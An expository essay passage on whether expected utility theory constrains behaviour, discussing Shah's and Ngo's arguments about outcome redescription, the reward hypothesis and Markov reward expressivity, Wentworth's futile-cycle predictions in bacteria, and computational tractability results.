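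Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences among lotteries, so the recipe doesn't refute it. Someone who ranks lotteries over complete histories in the Allais pattern, with the same histories as prizes in both choices, still violates independence. But we rarely see such rankings. We usually see only what a system does, which makes up a single history. If all we know is that the system chose this history over the others, we can always put it at the top of a consistent ranking.

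Shah later suggested treating the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs to compare. If the agent's preferences are transitive, a ranking of the 100 outcomes describes them all. If its preferences also satisfy the other axioms, 100 numbers describe its choices among infinitely many lotteries. The twitching robot's utility function isn't compact in this way, because we have to list everything the robot would do before we can write the function down, and it predicts nothing beyond that list.

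### Snapshots and trajectories

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo examined Shah's argument and largely agreed with it. He started by noting that the axioms concern hypothetical choices, all made at one moment, between mutually exclusive outcomes, whereas behaviour consists of actual choices spread out over time. To apply the axioms to behaviour, we have to decide what counts as an outcome, and Ngo compared two options.

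An outcome can be either a state, meaning a snapshot of the universe at an instant, or a whole trajectory. If outcomes are states, each state has its own fixed value, and the agent always acts to maximise the expected total value of the states to come.

Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If she cares only about which city she is in and how much money she has, she has wasted $150, since she could have stayed put. But if she cares about trajectories, she may prefer those that go in a circle. Yudkowsky used such a trip as an example of incoherence, so Ngo inferred that he couldn't have been thinking of preferences over trajectories. But no coherence theorem requires preferences to be about states.

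Ngo also thought that many reasonable preferences are not about states. Someone might want to write a book that finds a reader in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment doesn't contain enough information to settle whether they have succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a whole great song, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting bravely also care about more than how things end up.

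A physicist might object that the laws of nature are reversible, so the present state in principle contains the whole past. Ngo replied that preferences over states would then have all the same problems as preferences over trajectories.

Those problems arise even without the physics. The traveller never returns to exactly the state she left, because she is a little older and remembers the trip. So she is never in the same state twice, and no series of choices can show that her preferences among states are circular. We normally ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we consider them inconsistent, although only the second choice leads to a state in which they have an ice cream and remember refusing one. But the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory.

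When Ngo revised the essay, he added two more ways an agent can avoid being judged incoherent. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without violating the axioms. An agent with strange enough beliefs can justify almost any behaviour. For example, the traveller might have been convinced each time that a fortune was waiting in the next city.

Ngo concluded that to save the claim that capable agents will look coherent, we have to group states by the features humans consider important, and that the mathematics doesn't support the claim once we do. He preferred Shah's looser, openly subjective notion of goal-directed behaviour. He later added a note to the essay saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by its general argument. His doubts do little to support the claim, because any application of the theory to behaviour still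 needs a list of outcomes, and there is a trade-off between a coarse list, which leaves out things people care about, and a fine one, which rules out very little.

### Redescribing outcomes

Decision theorists had met the same trade-off long before, in the debate about the Allais choices. As mentioned earlier, the usual pattern becomes consistent if "nothing, after turning down a certain million" is a separate outcome from plain "nothing". We can work out how bad the new outcome has to be. Let plain nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and call the utility of the new outcome r. The certain million scores 1, and the gamble that competes with it scores

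0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.01 × r = 1.09 + 0.01r

which is less than 1 only if r is below −9. For this person, the drop from plain nothing to nothing after a refusal must be more than nine times the gap between nothing and $1 million. If $5 million were worth only 1.2, any r below −1 would be enough. The second Allais choice offers no certain million to turn down, so the larger prize still wins there.

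The most obvious reason to separate the two outcomes is that losing after a refusal would be more frustrating. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a case where frustration can't be the reason, because the draw takes place after the chooser's death, the money goes to their children, and the children never learn that there was a choice. The chooser may still prefer the certain prize. The relevant feature of the outcome is then that the chooser took a risk they could have avoided.

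In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky accepts that valuing a comfortable feeling of certainty isn't mathematically improper. But he points out that someone who defends their choices this way is claiming that their feelings during a minute of deciding matter more than what they are deciding about. That may be true when buying a stuffed animal, but it is much less plausible when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake. As the value of −9 illustrates, redescription removes the contradiction but commits the person to a very strong preference, which they may not recognise as their own.

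If there is no limit on redescription, though, every pattern of choice becomes consistent, just as in Shah's recipe. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts this but denies that it is a serious problem. Many respectable scientific theories can be tested only together with background assumptions, and we often have good evidence about what people want and believe. Players in the world chess championship want to win and can see where the pieces are. If one of them gave away a queen for nothing, we could say that the move didn't maximise expected utility. Many economists instead get testable predictions by assuming that people care only about material goods. This helps them derive results such as the law of demand, but it also makes anyone who cares about fairness count as irrational.

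The chess example is convincing because we know from the tournament what the players want. But that knowledge didn't come from the formula, and for many agents we have nothing comparable.

### Broome and Dreier on when outcomes differ

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on redescription in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. On his view, we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in some way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. Offered a choice between home and the mountains, he picks the mountains because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly.

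Maurice's apparently circular preferences are consistent if avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference. In that case, "home, having refused the mountains" is a different outcome from "home, having refused Rome", because only the first involves cowardice. A diner can treat "onion, having refused pineapple" as a separate outcome only if she has a reason of this kind.

Broome's limit makes the axioms meaningful again, but it requires a new assumption about which differences it is rational to care about. Broome accepts that people are sometimes rationally required to be indifferent, a requirement the axioms alone don't contain. People who like expected utility theory because it lets agents want anything would have to give up part of what attracted them to adopt this limit.

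The philosopher James Dreier tried to avoid this problem in a 1996 paper, *Rational Preference*. He separated practical preferences, which someone could act on, from impractical ones, which no choice could ever reveal. Maurice can't choose between staying home after turning down the mountains and staying home after turning down Rome, because he can't be in both situations at once. Dreier accepted that behaviour alone can therefore never prove that someone's preferences are circular. He proposed asking people how they think about their options. If Maurice says that staying home is the same to him whatever he turned down, then his preferences are circular.

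Dreier therefore doesn't need to judge which preferences are reasonable, but he does need an agent that can give honest and accurate answers. People often can't explain their own choices very well, and a pigeon can't explain its choices at all. Dreier also thought "maximise expected utility" was misleading advice. The useful advice is to satisfy the axioms, because someone who satisfies them already maximises expected utility, while someone who violates them has no utility function to maximise.

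Economists had a parallel argument about whether maximisation can be tested. In *On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis* (1981), Lawrence Boland considered the claim that every decision-maker maximises something. Nobody can verify this, because nobody can examine every decision-maker, and nobody can refute it, because a shopkeeper who isn't maximising profit might be maximising something else. Boland denied that this makes the claim true by definition, since it could be false without our being able to find out. In 1983, Bruce Caldwell disputed Boland's conclusion that criticism was futile.

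Boland's logical point applies directly to expected utility over histories, because Shah's recipe always provides something else the agent could be maximising, so the general claim can't be tested. The claims people use to make predictions are often specific enough to test. For example, observations can count against the claim that the shopkeeper maximises profit or has stable preferences among goods.

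### Putting limits on the utility function

Several people who accept Shah's recipe have suggested ways to restrict the theory so that it rules something out again.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, suggests assuming that agents have simple utility functions and simple beliefs. This leads to different predictions from assuming that they have simple policies. Suppose the river floods the path a man always takes home. He will look for another way if he has a simple goal, such as getting home dry, but he will walk into the water if he has a simple policy, such as turning left at the church. Demski expects simple goals to predict people better in unusual situations where they have time to think. But this is a claim about what agents are like, and Demski doesn't think the usual coherence arguments establish it.

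A preference for simple utility functions also doesn't rule out all of Shah's examples. It counts heavily against a random sequence of a million twitches, which needs a long description. But a robot that always twitches can be given a very short utility function: "1 if the robot twitches at every step, otherwise 0". More generally, the utility function in Shah's recipe is only slightly longer than the policy it describes, so a simple policy always has a fairly simple utility function.

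If a rule for judging histories can be written down, there is no need for a table with a separate verdict on every possible history. In an online discussion that included the commenter keith_wynroe, one participant argued that a policy of following moral rules could be recast as a criterion over histories, but that describing it would take about 2^(10^80) bits. The table might be that long, but stating the moral rules would be enough to describe the criterion.

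Ngo raised a different objection to Demski's suggestion. Many people follow moral rules regardless of the results, and their goals are simple in ordinary language but look very complicated in utility theory. Demski agreed that it is often better to describe such people as following simple policies. An observer then needs a way to decide whether to describe an agent with a policy or a utility function, and utility theory doesn't provide one.

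Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed in a comment on Ngo's essay that two histories should count as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our world, such as natural selection or an engineer training a system, is likely to favour one over the other. For example, a robot that makes ten twitches, each to the left or the right, can produce 1,024 different sequences. If no process that shapes robots favours any sequence over another, all 1,024 belong to the same outcome and must have the same utility, so no utility function can rank the sequence the robot actually produced above the rest.

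Grouping blocks Shah's recipe in its original form, but the robot still maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the whole group and 0 to everything else. We can no longer claim that the theory explains the exact sequence, but twitching still isn't irrational. To rule it out, we have to assume something about which groups the agent ranks highly.

Yudkowsky's reply to Shah's objection makes an assumption of this kind. He argued that training which grades later results would penalise a system for running in circles, and that natural selection does the same to animals, so an overwhelming desire for histories full of circular trades wouldn't survive either process. One commenter called this argument reasonable but said it supplies a premise that Shah had said was missing. It explains why systems trained in a certain way would care about results, which doesn't follow from coherence alone.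 The commenter is right that the argument needs this extra premise. The premise is plausible for a system whose training rewards results, but much less so for one trained to imitate somebody else's actions.

Wentworth objected that "all behaviour can be rationalised" is misleading, because it is true only if we choose an uninteresting notion of outcomes. He would measure coherence using resources. If we specify what an agent has in limited supply and what it uses those resources to get, the theory can be proved wrong, even when applied to a bacterium searching for food. If money is only a means for the circular traveller, she has lost $150, however much she liked the scenery. Shah agreed, but pointed out that this adds the assumption that the agent doesn't care how it uses its resources. The assumption fails if the traveller enjoys paying train fares or wants her money to support the railway.

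Wentworth also suggested looking at everything a system would do, including in situations that never arise. This helps a great deal if outcomes don't include the system's own actions. Suppose a traveller faces two doors, with Cardiff behind the left one and Bangkok behind the right, and picks the left. If she would still pick the left door with the cities swapped, she chooses Cardiff over Bangkok in one case and Bangkok over Cardiff in the other. By the reasoning of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, her policy is optimal only if both cities have the same value.

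If outcomes include actions, someone who chooses a left-hand door may simply like left-hand doors. Shah's recipe starts from the complete policy, which covers what that person would do in every situation. So knowing more about their hypothetical behaviour rules anything out only if we also limit what they can care about. Shah accepted that expected utility theory has content when we know a system's hypothetical behaviour, but replied that he was targeting a more abstract argument whose only assumption is that the system is intelligent.

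### From histories to rewards

Researchers in reinforcement learning have turned this kind of limit into an exact axiom. In this field, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward it receives at each step. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of these rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

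In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues take a goal to be a set of preferences among lotteries over finite histories. A history is a sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility function over histories. The reward hypothesis is then trivially true if rewards can depend on everything that has happened so far, because we can make the reward for each step equal to the change it makes to the history's utility. If a history's utility goes from 0 to 3 to 2 to 7 over three steps, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7.

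Such a reward may be impossible to compute in practice, because it requires a complete memory of the past. It can also encode any preferences over histories that satisfy the four axioms, including those in Shah's recipe. Bowling and colleagues therefore ask when a reward that depends only on the latest step, called a Markov reward, is enough. They show that one more axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, is necessary and sufficient.

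The axiom is about putting the same first step in front of two different histories. Let t·A be history A with step t added at the start. For each step t there has to be a number γ between 0 and 1 such that, for any A and B,

[1/(1 + γ)] (t·A) + [γ/(1 + γ)] B ∼ [1/(1 + γ)] (t·B) + [γ/(1 + γ)] A

In terms of utility, this means that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ × (u(A) − u(B))

Adding the step can shrink the gap between A and B, or leave it unchanged, but can't reverse it. When the axiom holds, the utility of a history has a simple form:

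u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for step t, h is the rest of the history, and γ(t) is a discount, which determines how much the rest counts. The discount can be different for different steps.

For example, suppose a day in Cardiff is worth 10 to a traveller and a day in Amsterdam is worth 4. A night on a train has a reward of −2 and a discount factor of 0.5. The train followed by Cardiff is worth −2 + 0.5 × 10 = 3, and the train followed by Amsterdam is worth −2 + 0.5 × 4 = 0. Taking the train first reduces the difference in value between the cities from 6 to 3.

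We can test the axiom directly by offering the traveller two lotteries. The first gives a 2/3 chance of the train followed by Cardiff and a 1/3 chance of Amsterdam without the train. The second gives a 2/3 chance of the train followed by Amsterdam and a 1/3 chance of Cardiff without the train. The first is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 4 = 10/3 and the second 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 10 = 10/3, so she is indifferent between them, as the axiom requires.

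Suppose the discount is always 1 and the traveller has an even chance of visiting each city. If one of the two trips has to start with a night on the train, the axiom requires her not to care which. Her chance of a night on the train is the same either way, and the axiom doesn't let her mind the delay more when it comes before the better trip.

Ngo's example of a timeless book shows what the axiom excludes. In a shortened version, the author wants someone to read the book in each of three years, and nothing less will do. A two-year history in which someone reads the book both years and one in which nobody reads it both fail to achieve the goal, so both have a utility of 0. If we add a year with a reader to the start of each, the first history achieves the goal and has a utility of 1, while the second still has a utility of 0. No discount can turn a gap of 0 into a gap of 1, so no Markov reward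 can express this goal.

The author can avoid the problem by keeping a tally of the consecutive years in which someone has read the book. If each year's observation includes the tally, a reward of 1 for reaching three and 0 for everything else expresses the goal exactly. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting rewards depend on what a system's designer observes, which may be more than the system itself can observe. Which goals the axiom rules out therefore depends on what we take each observation to contain. Ngo's point about false records still applies, since the tally expresses the author's goal only if it is accurate.

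The original four axioms also exclude some goals that engineers use. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible, provided that it expects no more than one scrape a day. A fast plan gives ten trips and two scrapes, and a slow plan gives six trips and one scrape, so the firm prefers the slow plan. Now suppose that, under either plan, a coin toss decides whether the taxi goes out or stays in the garage. The fast plan then gives five trips and one scrape on average, which is within the limit, and the slow plan gives three trips. The firm now prefers the fast plan, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with this kind of limit can also violate continuity.

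*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals in which every value is comparable with every other on a single scale. This is the completeness assumption again, and here it limits what designers can ask a system to do.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that Markov rewards can't express some simple tasks. In one, an agent moves around a grid and has to keep going in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The acceptable policies are always up, always down, always left and always right. No Markov reward makes these four better than all the others if the agent's state is just its position on the grid.

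Another of their tasks has a short proof. The agent has two possible actions in each of two states, and has to choose a different action in each. Imagine a guard who visits two rooms every night and can leave the light on or off in each. The owner wants exactly one light on, and doesn't care which. Let the rewards be a for leaving the first light on and b for leaving it off, and c and d for the same actions in the second room. For both acceptable policies to be best, they must have the same total, V:

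a + d = V and b + c = V

Adding these together and rearranging gives

(a + c) + (b + d) = 2V

The first bracket is the total for leaving both lights on, and the second is the total for leaving both off. If one is less than V, the other must be more than V. So if no policy is better than the acceptable ones, the two unacceptable policies are just as good.

The guard's task violates Temporal γ-Indifference because the first step reverses the ranking of what follows. Leaving the second light off is better if the first was left on, and worse if the first was left off. As with the book, a richer observation solves the problem. If the guard's observation in the second room includes whether the first light is on, the reward can depend on that.

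Abel and colleagues also discuss tasks that concern situations the agent never reaches. An employer might want a guard who wouldn't steal even if someone left the safe open. If nobody ever does, an honest guard and an opportunist produce identical histories, so no reward can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues rule out a preference for the honest guard by assumption, since their framework treats two policies as equally good if they lead to the same histories with the same probabilities. So even preferences over whole histories can't take into account what someone would have done, which people care about.

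These failures extend beyond a few contrived examples. Abel and colleagues devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or shows that none exists. They tested it in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies as tasks for each setting. In nearly every setting, rewards could express some of these tasks but not all. The share they could express tended to fall as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them.

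The extra axiom excludes these goals, but it doesn't exclude Shah's twitching robot. We can give a reward of 1 for each twitch and 0 for anything else, and set the discount to 0 after any other action so that no later reward can make up for it. Twitching at every step is then the best policy. The same method works for any policy that depends only on the latest observation. The circular traveller chooses where to go next based only on the city she is in, so we can assign a reward to each leg of her trip, and the axiom doesn't exclude her either.

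To count her trip as a mistake, we have to stop the reward from depending on her actions. Suppose it depends only on which city she is in, minus whatever she spends. She would do better to go to her favourite of the three cities and stay there, since she would enjoy it every day and stop paying fares. This version of the theory rules out going round in circles, but it also rules out travelling for its own sake.

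## What must be supplied to apply the theory in a new domain?

The decision to count only the traveller's cities and fares doesn't come from the formula. Anyone who applies expected utility theory to a real system has to make several such decisions before getting a prediction.

A complete model, such as the one Levine sets out, specifies the possible states of the world, what the agent can observe and do, how many steps it has, how it expects its actions to change things, and the utility of every trajectory. The author of a textbook problem can simply state all of this. Someone studying a real system has to settle at least five questions:

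- Where does the agent end and where do its surroundings begin? A company board can have circular preferences even if each director's are consistent, so it matters whether the agent is the board or a director.
- Which options does the agent have? Someone who stays in Cardiff shows no preference for Cardiff over Bangkok if there are no flights, or if she doesn't know about them.
- Which outcomes count as different? Staying at home may or may not be the same outcome whatever the person turned down to do it.
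- What counts as a resource, meaning something the agent values only for what it can get with it? For the circular traveller, money may or may not be one.
- Over what period should the agent's choices make sense? A squirrel burying nuts seems to waste energy if we watch it for an afternoon, but not if we watch it until spring.

### Wentworth's bacterium

In the comments on the 2021 exchange, Wentworth applied the theory to bacteria. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, membrane lipids and much else, and it can often convert one substance, A, into another, B, and back again. This is useful because its surroundings are sometimes rich in A and sometimes in B. Suppose that turning A into B uses one unit of an energy carrier, such as ATP, and that turning B back into A recovers none of it.

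Wentworth predicted that, at any given time, we can assign a value to each substance such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose inputs are worth more than its products. Let a and b be the values of A and B, and let e be the value of a charged energy carrier compared with a spent one. If the cell is turning A into B, then

a + e ≤ b

and if it is turning B into A, then

b ≤ a

If it is doing both at once, both inequalities hold. Adding them gives a + b + e ≤ a + b, so

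e ≤ 0

A cell that runs both reactions therefore behaves as if energy were worth nothing. If energy is worth something, the cell should run at most one of them. For example, let e be 2. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 5, the cell should make B, because the inputs are worth 3 and the product is worth 5. If A is worth 4 and B is worth 5, it should run neither reaction, because making B would use inputs worth 6 to get a product worth 5, and making A would use an input worth 5 to get a product worth 4.

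The same reasoning covers longer loops. If a series of reactions restores every substance except n units of energy, adding the inequalities gives n × e ≤ 0. Wentworth called such predictions trivial for anyone who understands the theory well, because they amount to the claim that organisms don't waste resources.

The theory as described so far has no probabilities, so it is not yet expected utility theory. Wentworth also sketched a version for resources that an organism stores, such as fat. Suppose a unit of fat is worth 1 in times of plenty and 9 in a famine. If the organism gives famine a weight of 0.25, the fat is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. The weights should reflect what usually followed similar conditions in the organism's ancestral environment, and they must be the same for everything it stores. The prediction fails if the rate at which the organism trades fat for protein implies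 a 25% chance of famine, but the rate at which it trades fat for sugar implies 60%.

Wentworth had to answer all five questions to get this far. The agent is a single cell. Its options are the reactions it can control, which excludes spontaneous ones, since a cell can do little about those except keep the ingredients apart. Outcomes differ only in how much of each substance there is, energy is a resource, and the values apply at one moment.

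### Cycles that burn energy

The prediction rules out what biologists call a futile cycle, in which a cell runs two opposing pathways at once and loses energy as a result. Jakowec and Finkel (2025), in *Controlled burn*, review many examples in bacteria.

The classic example closely matches Wentworth's pair of reactions. When a cell breaks down sugar, it uses ATP to turn fructose-6-phosphate into fructose-1,6-bisphosphate. When it builds sugar, it reverses this step without getting the ATP back. *Escherichia coli metabolism under short-term repetitive substrate dynamics* (Vasilakou, van Loosdrecht and Wahl, 2020) states that cells usually control this cycle so tightly that they lose very little energy through it, which Wentworth's argument predicts.

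Other cycles fit less well. Vasilakou and colleagues cite measurements of a different cycle in *E. coli*, which used a larger share of the cells' ATP when they grew more slowly. That share reached 8.2% when the population took nearly three days to double, though one would expect energy to be most precious when cells are growing slowly on little food.

The derivation allows this if energy is worth nothing to the cell. Jakowec and Finkel suggest that some laboratory cultures that biologists describe as short of energy may have plenty. *In silico co-factor balance estimation using constraint-based modelling informs metabolic engineering* reports that capping the usual outlet for spare ATP in computer models of *E. coli* sent the surplus through futile cycles instead.

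We can check the value of energy separately by making cells burn extra ATP and seeing whether they grow more slowly. *Pathway engineering strategies for improved product yield in yeast-based industrial ethanol production* describes one such change to yeast that cut its growth rate by 26%, and another that had no effect on growth. Energy clearly had value in the first case. If the same test slowed the growth of bacteria that were running a futile cycle, we could not explain the cycle by saying that energy had no value.

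### What a cycle might be for

The other way to explain a futile cycle is to find something useful that it does. Biologists have proposed several functions, including heat production, finer control, faster switching and signalling.

Running a reaction and its reverse at the same time gives a cell finer control over net output. Suppose the forward reaction runs at 100 units a second and the reverse reaction at 95, for a net output of 5. Speeding up the forward reaction by 5% doubles the net output to 10. Without the reverse reaction, the same adjustment would raise output from 5 to only 5.25. However, the cell burns ATP on the 95 units a second that are converted and then converted back.

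Faster switching matters to bacteria whose food supply keeps changing. Jakowec and Finkel describe a computer model in which *E. coli* cells that kept the enzymes for both directions ready wasted more energy but resumed growth sooner when their food changed. Vasilakou and colleagues repeatedly fed a culture of real cells for 20 seconds and then gave it nothing for 380 seconds, for more than a week. The culture received as much food as a steadily fed one but produced 30% less new cell material. Futile cycles that let cells switch quickly could explain the loss, but so could the resources used to replace proteins. Vasilakou and colleagues present the cycles as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

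If a function is worth s to the cell each time it goes round the cycle, the condition e ≤ 0 becomes e ≤ s. The function has to be worth at least as much as the energy it uses. This makes explanations of this kind testable, and some have done badly:

- Biochemistry textbooks have used the fructose cycle to explain how bumblebees warm up before flying. *Mitochondrial glycerol 3-phosphate facilitates bumblebee pre-flight thermogenesis* cites an estimate that it supplies less than 7% of the heat they need.
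- Jakowec and Finkel's laboratory found a cycle in *E. coli* that repeatedly builds the sugar trehalose and splits it again. They think it helps the cell monitor its carbon supply. But when they deleted the enzyme that splits trehalose, the mutants had more ATP and outcompeted normal cells. The deletion also changed the cells' signalling, so the saved energy may not be the whole reason.

A cell may avoid a futile cycle for reasons other than saving energy. Many biologists thought that bacteria switch off the enzyme pyruvate kinase while building sugar because leaving it on would waste energy in a futile cycle. In *Allosteric regulation of pyruvate kinase enables efficient and robust gluconeogenesis*, researchers studied *Bacillus subtilis* mutants that couldn't regulate the enzyme properly, and deleted another enzyme that the cycle needs. Breaking the cycle fixed none of the mutants' problems,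 so wasted energy wasn't the cause.

### Whether the prediction can fail

Wentworth expected some exceptions and thought they would be informative. For example, if a cell seems to waste energy, it is probably doing something useful that biologists haven't yet understood. One commenter objected that this made it sound as if no evidence could count against the theory. Wentworth replied that the hidden function was itself a prediction, and that if researchers investigated an anomaly and found no such function, that would be very strong evidence against the theory.

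Another commenter quoted a case where this way of thinking had helped. The neuroanatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal couldn't see why some nerve cells had their cell bodies off to one side, since this seemed to slow their signals down. He had wrongly assumed that every signal had to pass through the cell body. Once he dropped that assumption, the layout looked like a way to save time, space and material.

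The theory could fail Wentworth's test, but the test sets no limit on how long to search for a function. A biologist who has ruled out heat and faster switching can always suspect that the cycle has a function nobody has thought of. The test is much stronger if researchers name the function first and then check whether cells without the cycle do worse in the conditions where it should help.

Wentworth named some exceptions in advance, including fast switching, where cells burn energy to respond quickly, and burning energy to hold a concentration steady. But Wentworth expected these exceptions mainly in the networks that cells use for signalling, and thought they would mostly not be an issue in metabolism. Jakowec and Finkel argue that metabolism is itself a signalling network, which makes the exceptions harder to ignore there.

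Analysts can also rescue the prediction by changing their answers to the five questions:

- Some nitrogen-fixing bacteria spend energy taking up ammonium that they have just lost as ammonia. The ammonia leaks straight through the membrane, so preventing the leak may not be one of the cell's options.
- *Staphylococcus aureus* cells with plenty of glucose can produce enough acetate to kill some of them. This is a disaster for those cells, but their remains feed the survivors and help to build the colony's protective film. The waste makes more sense if the agent is the colony.
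- *Constraint-Based Model of Shewanella oneidensis MR-1 Metabolism* suggests that this bacterium may waste energy in oxygen-rich laboratory cultures because it evolved where oxygen was scarce. The behaviour might then be efficient in the environment that shaped it.

Each of these may be correct, and some can be checked independently, as when a chemist measures a leak. But an analyst who may change any answer after seeing the outcome can reconcile the prediction with almost any result.

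### Fluid dynamics and health points

Ngo called Wentworth's bacterium a very useful example of an advance prediction, but he objected to applying the theory where nobody has done this sort of work. He compared that to applying fluid dynamics to the economy. The equations of fluid dynamics contain quantities such as density and viscosity, and until someone defines the viscosity of money, they can't be used to make falsifiable claims about the economy.

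Ngo thought more respectable ideas had the same problem. Cultural evolution is real and important, but he considered the term "evolution" more an evocative metaphor than a fundamental truth. He wouldn't rely on it in very new circumstances, such as a world where AI systems shape culture.

One commenter pointed out that addition, though never false, is unsuitable for some problems. A litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes slightly less than two litres, although the masses add up exactly. Vaniver, like Yudkowsky, thought it better to ask whether a theory is relevant to a domain than to ask what it predicts.

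In a reply to Grace's essay on coherence, Ngo also compared expected utility to health points in computer games. Characters in many games die when their health points run out, and we could prove theorems about health points, for example that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer too much damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Ngo thought that expected utility, similarly, is clearly related to something real, but that nobody yet understands the relationship well. So when Grace claimed that agents with weak goals have a reason to become expected utility maximisers, Ngo objected that he didn't know what this meant, not that it was false.

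Another commenter used the comparison to defend the theory, imagining a proof that doctors deciding whom to treat first should act as if each patient had a number of health points, with similar injuries taking away similar amounts. The commenter argued that this would be a huge advance, even if the proof relied on an intuitive idea of "damage". Ngo agreed that such a system could help doctors set priorities, and compared this to how economists use utility. But he thought it would be a bad guide for designing an artificial liver, because the designer needs to know about cells, tissues and metabolic pathways, and the goal of maximizing health points doesn't provide that knowledge. Similarly, he doubted that anyone could understand an agent's goals well without discussing its concepts, instincts and desires.

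This exchange suggests a way to tell a useful abstraction from a metaphor. Health points would be useful to doctors if a given injury took away about the same number of points in different patients, and if the totals predicted who died. Wentworth's values can be tested in a similar way, because ATP must have the same value in every reaction the cell is running. Biologists can also identify the substances and measure the reactions without first deciding what the cell wants. The theory therefore applies much better to the bacterium than viscosity does to money. But applying it is more like using health points to set priorities than like designing a liver, because the values summarise which reactions run and don't explain how the cell controls them.

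### Limits on computation

Even after an analyst has answered all five questions, the agent may be unable to work out which option is best. An agent that chooses between two actions at each of 50 steps has about a quadrillion possible sequences to compare. Levine calls the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback.

A problem with many possibilities isn't necessarily hard, because there may be a shortcut. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks which utility functions allow a shortcut for an agent that makes many related choices under risk, such as an investor with dozens of assets or a shopper in a large store. The agent's behaviour is tractable if a computer could produce it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. This generous standard excludes only behaviour that computer scientists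 think no algorithm could produce in a reasonable time.

The first result is about agents that treat their choices as interchangeable, as an investor might treat income from different assets. Such an agent can tractably maximise expected utility only if its utility function is additively separable:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Each choice then contributes utility regardless of the others, so the agent can make them one at a time. With 30 choices between two options each, it has to evaluate 60 options instead of more than a billion combinations. Economists call making choices separately "narrow choice bracketing" and often treat it as a human failing.

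Additive separability is very restrictive. Suppose an investor cares only about total income, and f(x) is the utility of a total of x. If two assets can each pay 0 or 1, separability requires

f(2) − f(1) = f(1) − f(0)

The second unit of income has to add as much utility as the first. If this holds for all amounts, f is a straight line, so the investor can't be averse to risk. Bernoulli's pauper, who values each extra ducat less than the last, could not tractably maximise expected utility over a large enough collection of risky assets.

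If the choices aren't interchangeable, the utility function has to be what Camara calls Hadwiger separable, which allows a limited number of interactions between choices. Camara's example is someone choosing a place to live, a sunscreen and a winter coat. The choices of sunscreen and coat both depend on the location but not on each other, so the person can find the best of each for every location and then compare the locations. With ten locations and 20 such purchases, each with five options, this means evaluating 1,000 options instead of nearly a quadrillion combinations.

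The first result depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The second depends on a stronger conjecture, also unproved. Camara shows that anyone who could quickly make the best choices for other utility functions could also quickly solve problems for which computer scientists have found no fast method after decades of work.

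Camara also finds that, for many objectives, no tractable way of choosing that satisfies the expected utility axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable payoff, however small. Some tractable shortcuts that violate the axioms can guarantee a substantial fraction, such as a half or two-thirds. An agent with limited computing power can therefore lose much more by obeying the axioms than by violating them, even though, according to money-pump arguments, incoherent agents lose out.

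These results apply only to rules for choosing that have to work for every problem of a certain kind, and they describe how fast the work grows as the problems get bigger. Someone with 12 yes-or-no decisions has only 4,096 combinations, so a computer can check them all. An observer may also be unable to tell that an agent's preferences are intractable. Camara cites a 2011 result by Echenique and colleagues about consumers choosing without risk. If any preferences fit a finite record of a consumer's purchases, some tractable preferences fit it too.

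In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use Camara's work to argue against the assumption that people and advanced AI systems maximise expected utility. They argue that intractable utility functions are less plausible descriptions of what people want. For example, someone could prefer road networks that let a salesperson visit every city for less than a certain cost. Checking whether a network qualifies can be extremely hard, so this person would often struggle to tell which of two networks they preferred. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also conclude that an AI system with limited computing power may do better by not maximising expected utility exactly.

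Some argue that most utility functions are intractable to maximise coherently. Camara makes a similar claim in *high dimensional decision theory*, but only for agents with many choices to make at once. Camara's claim therefore gives little reason to doubt that a simple system with a few options could maximise expected utility.

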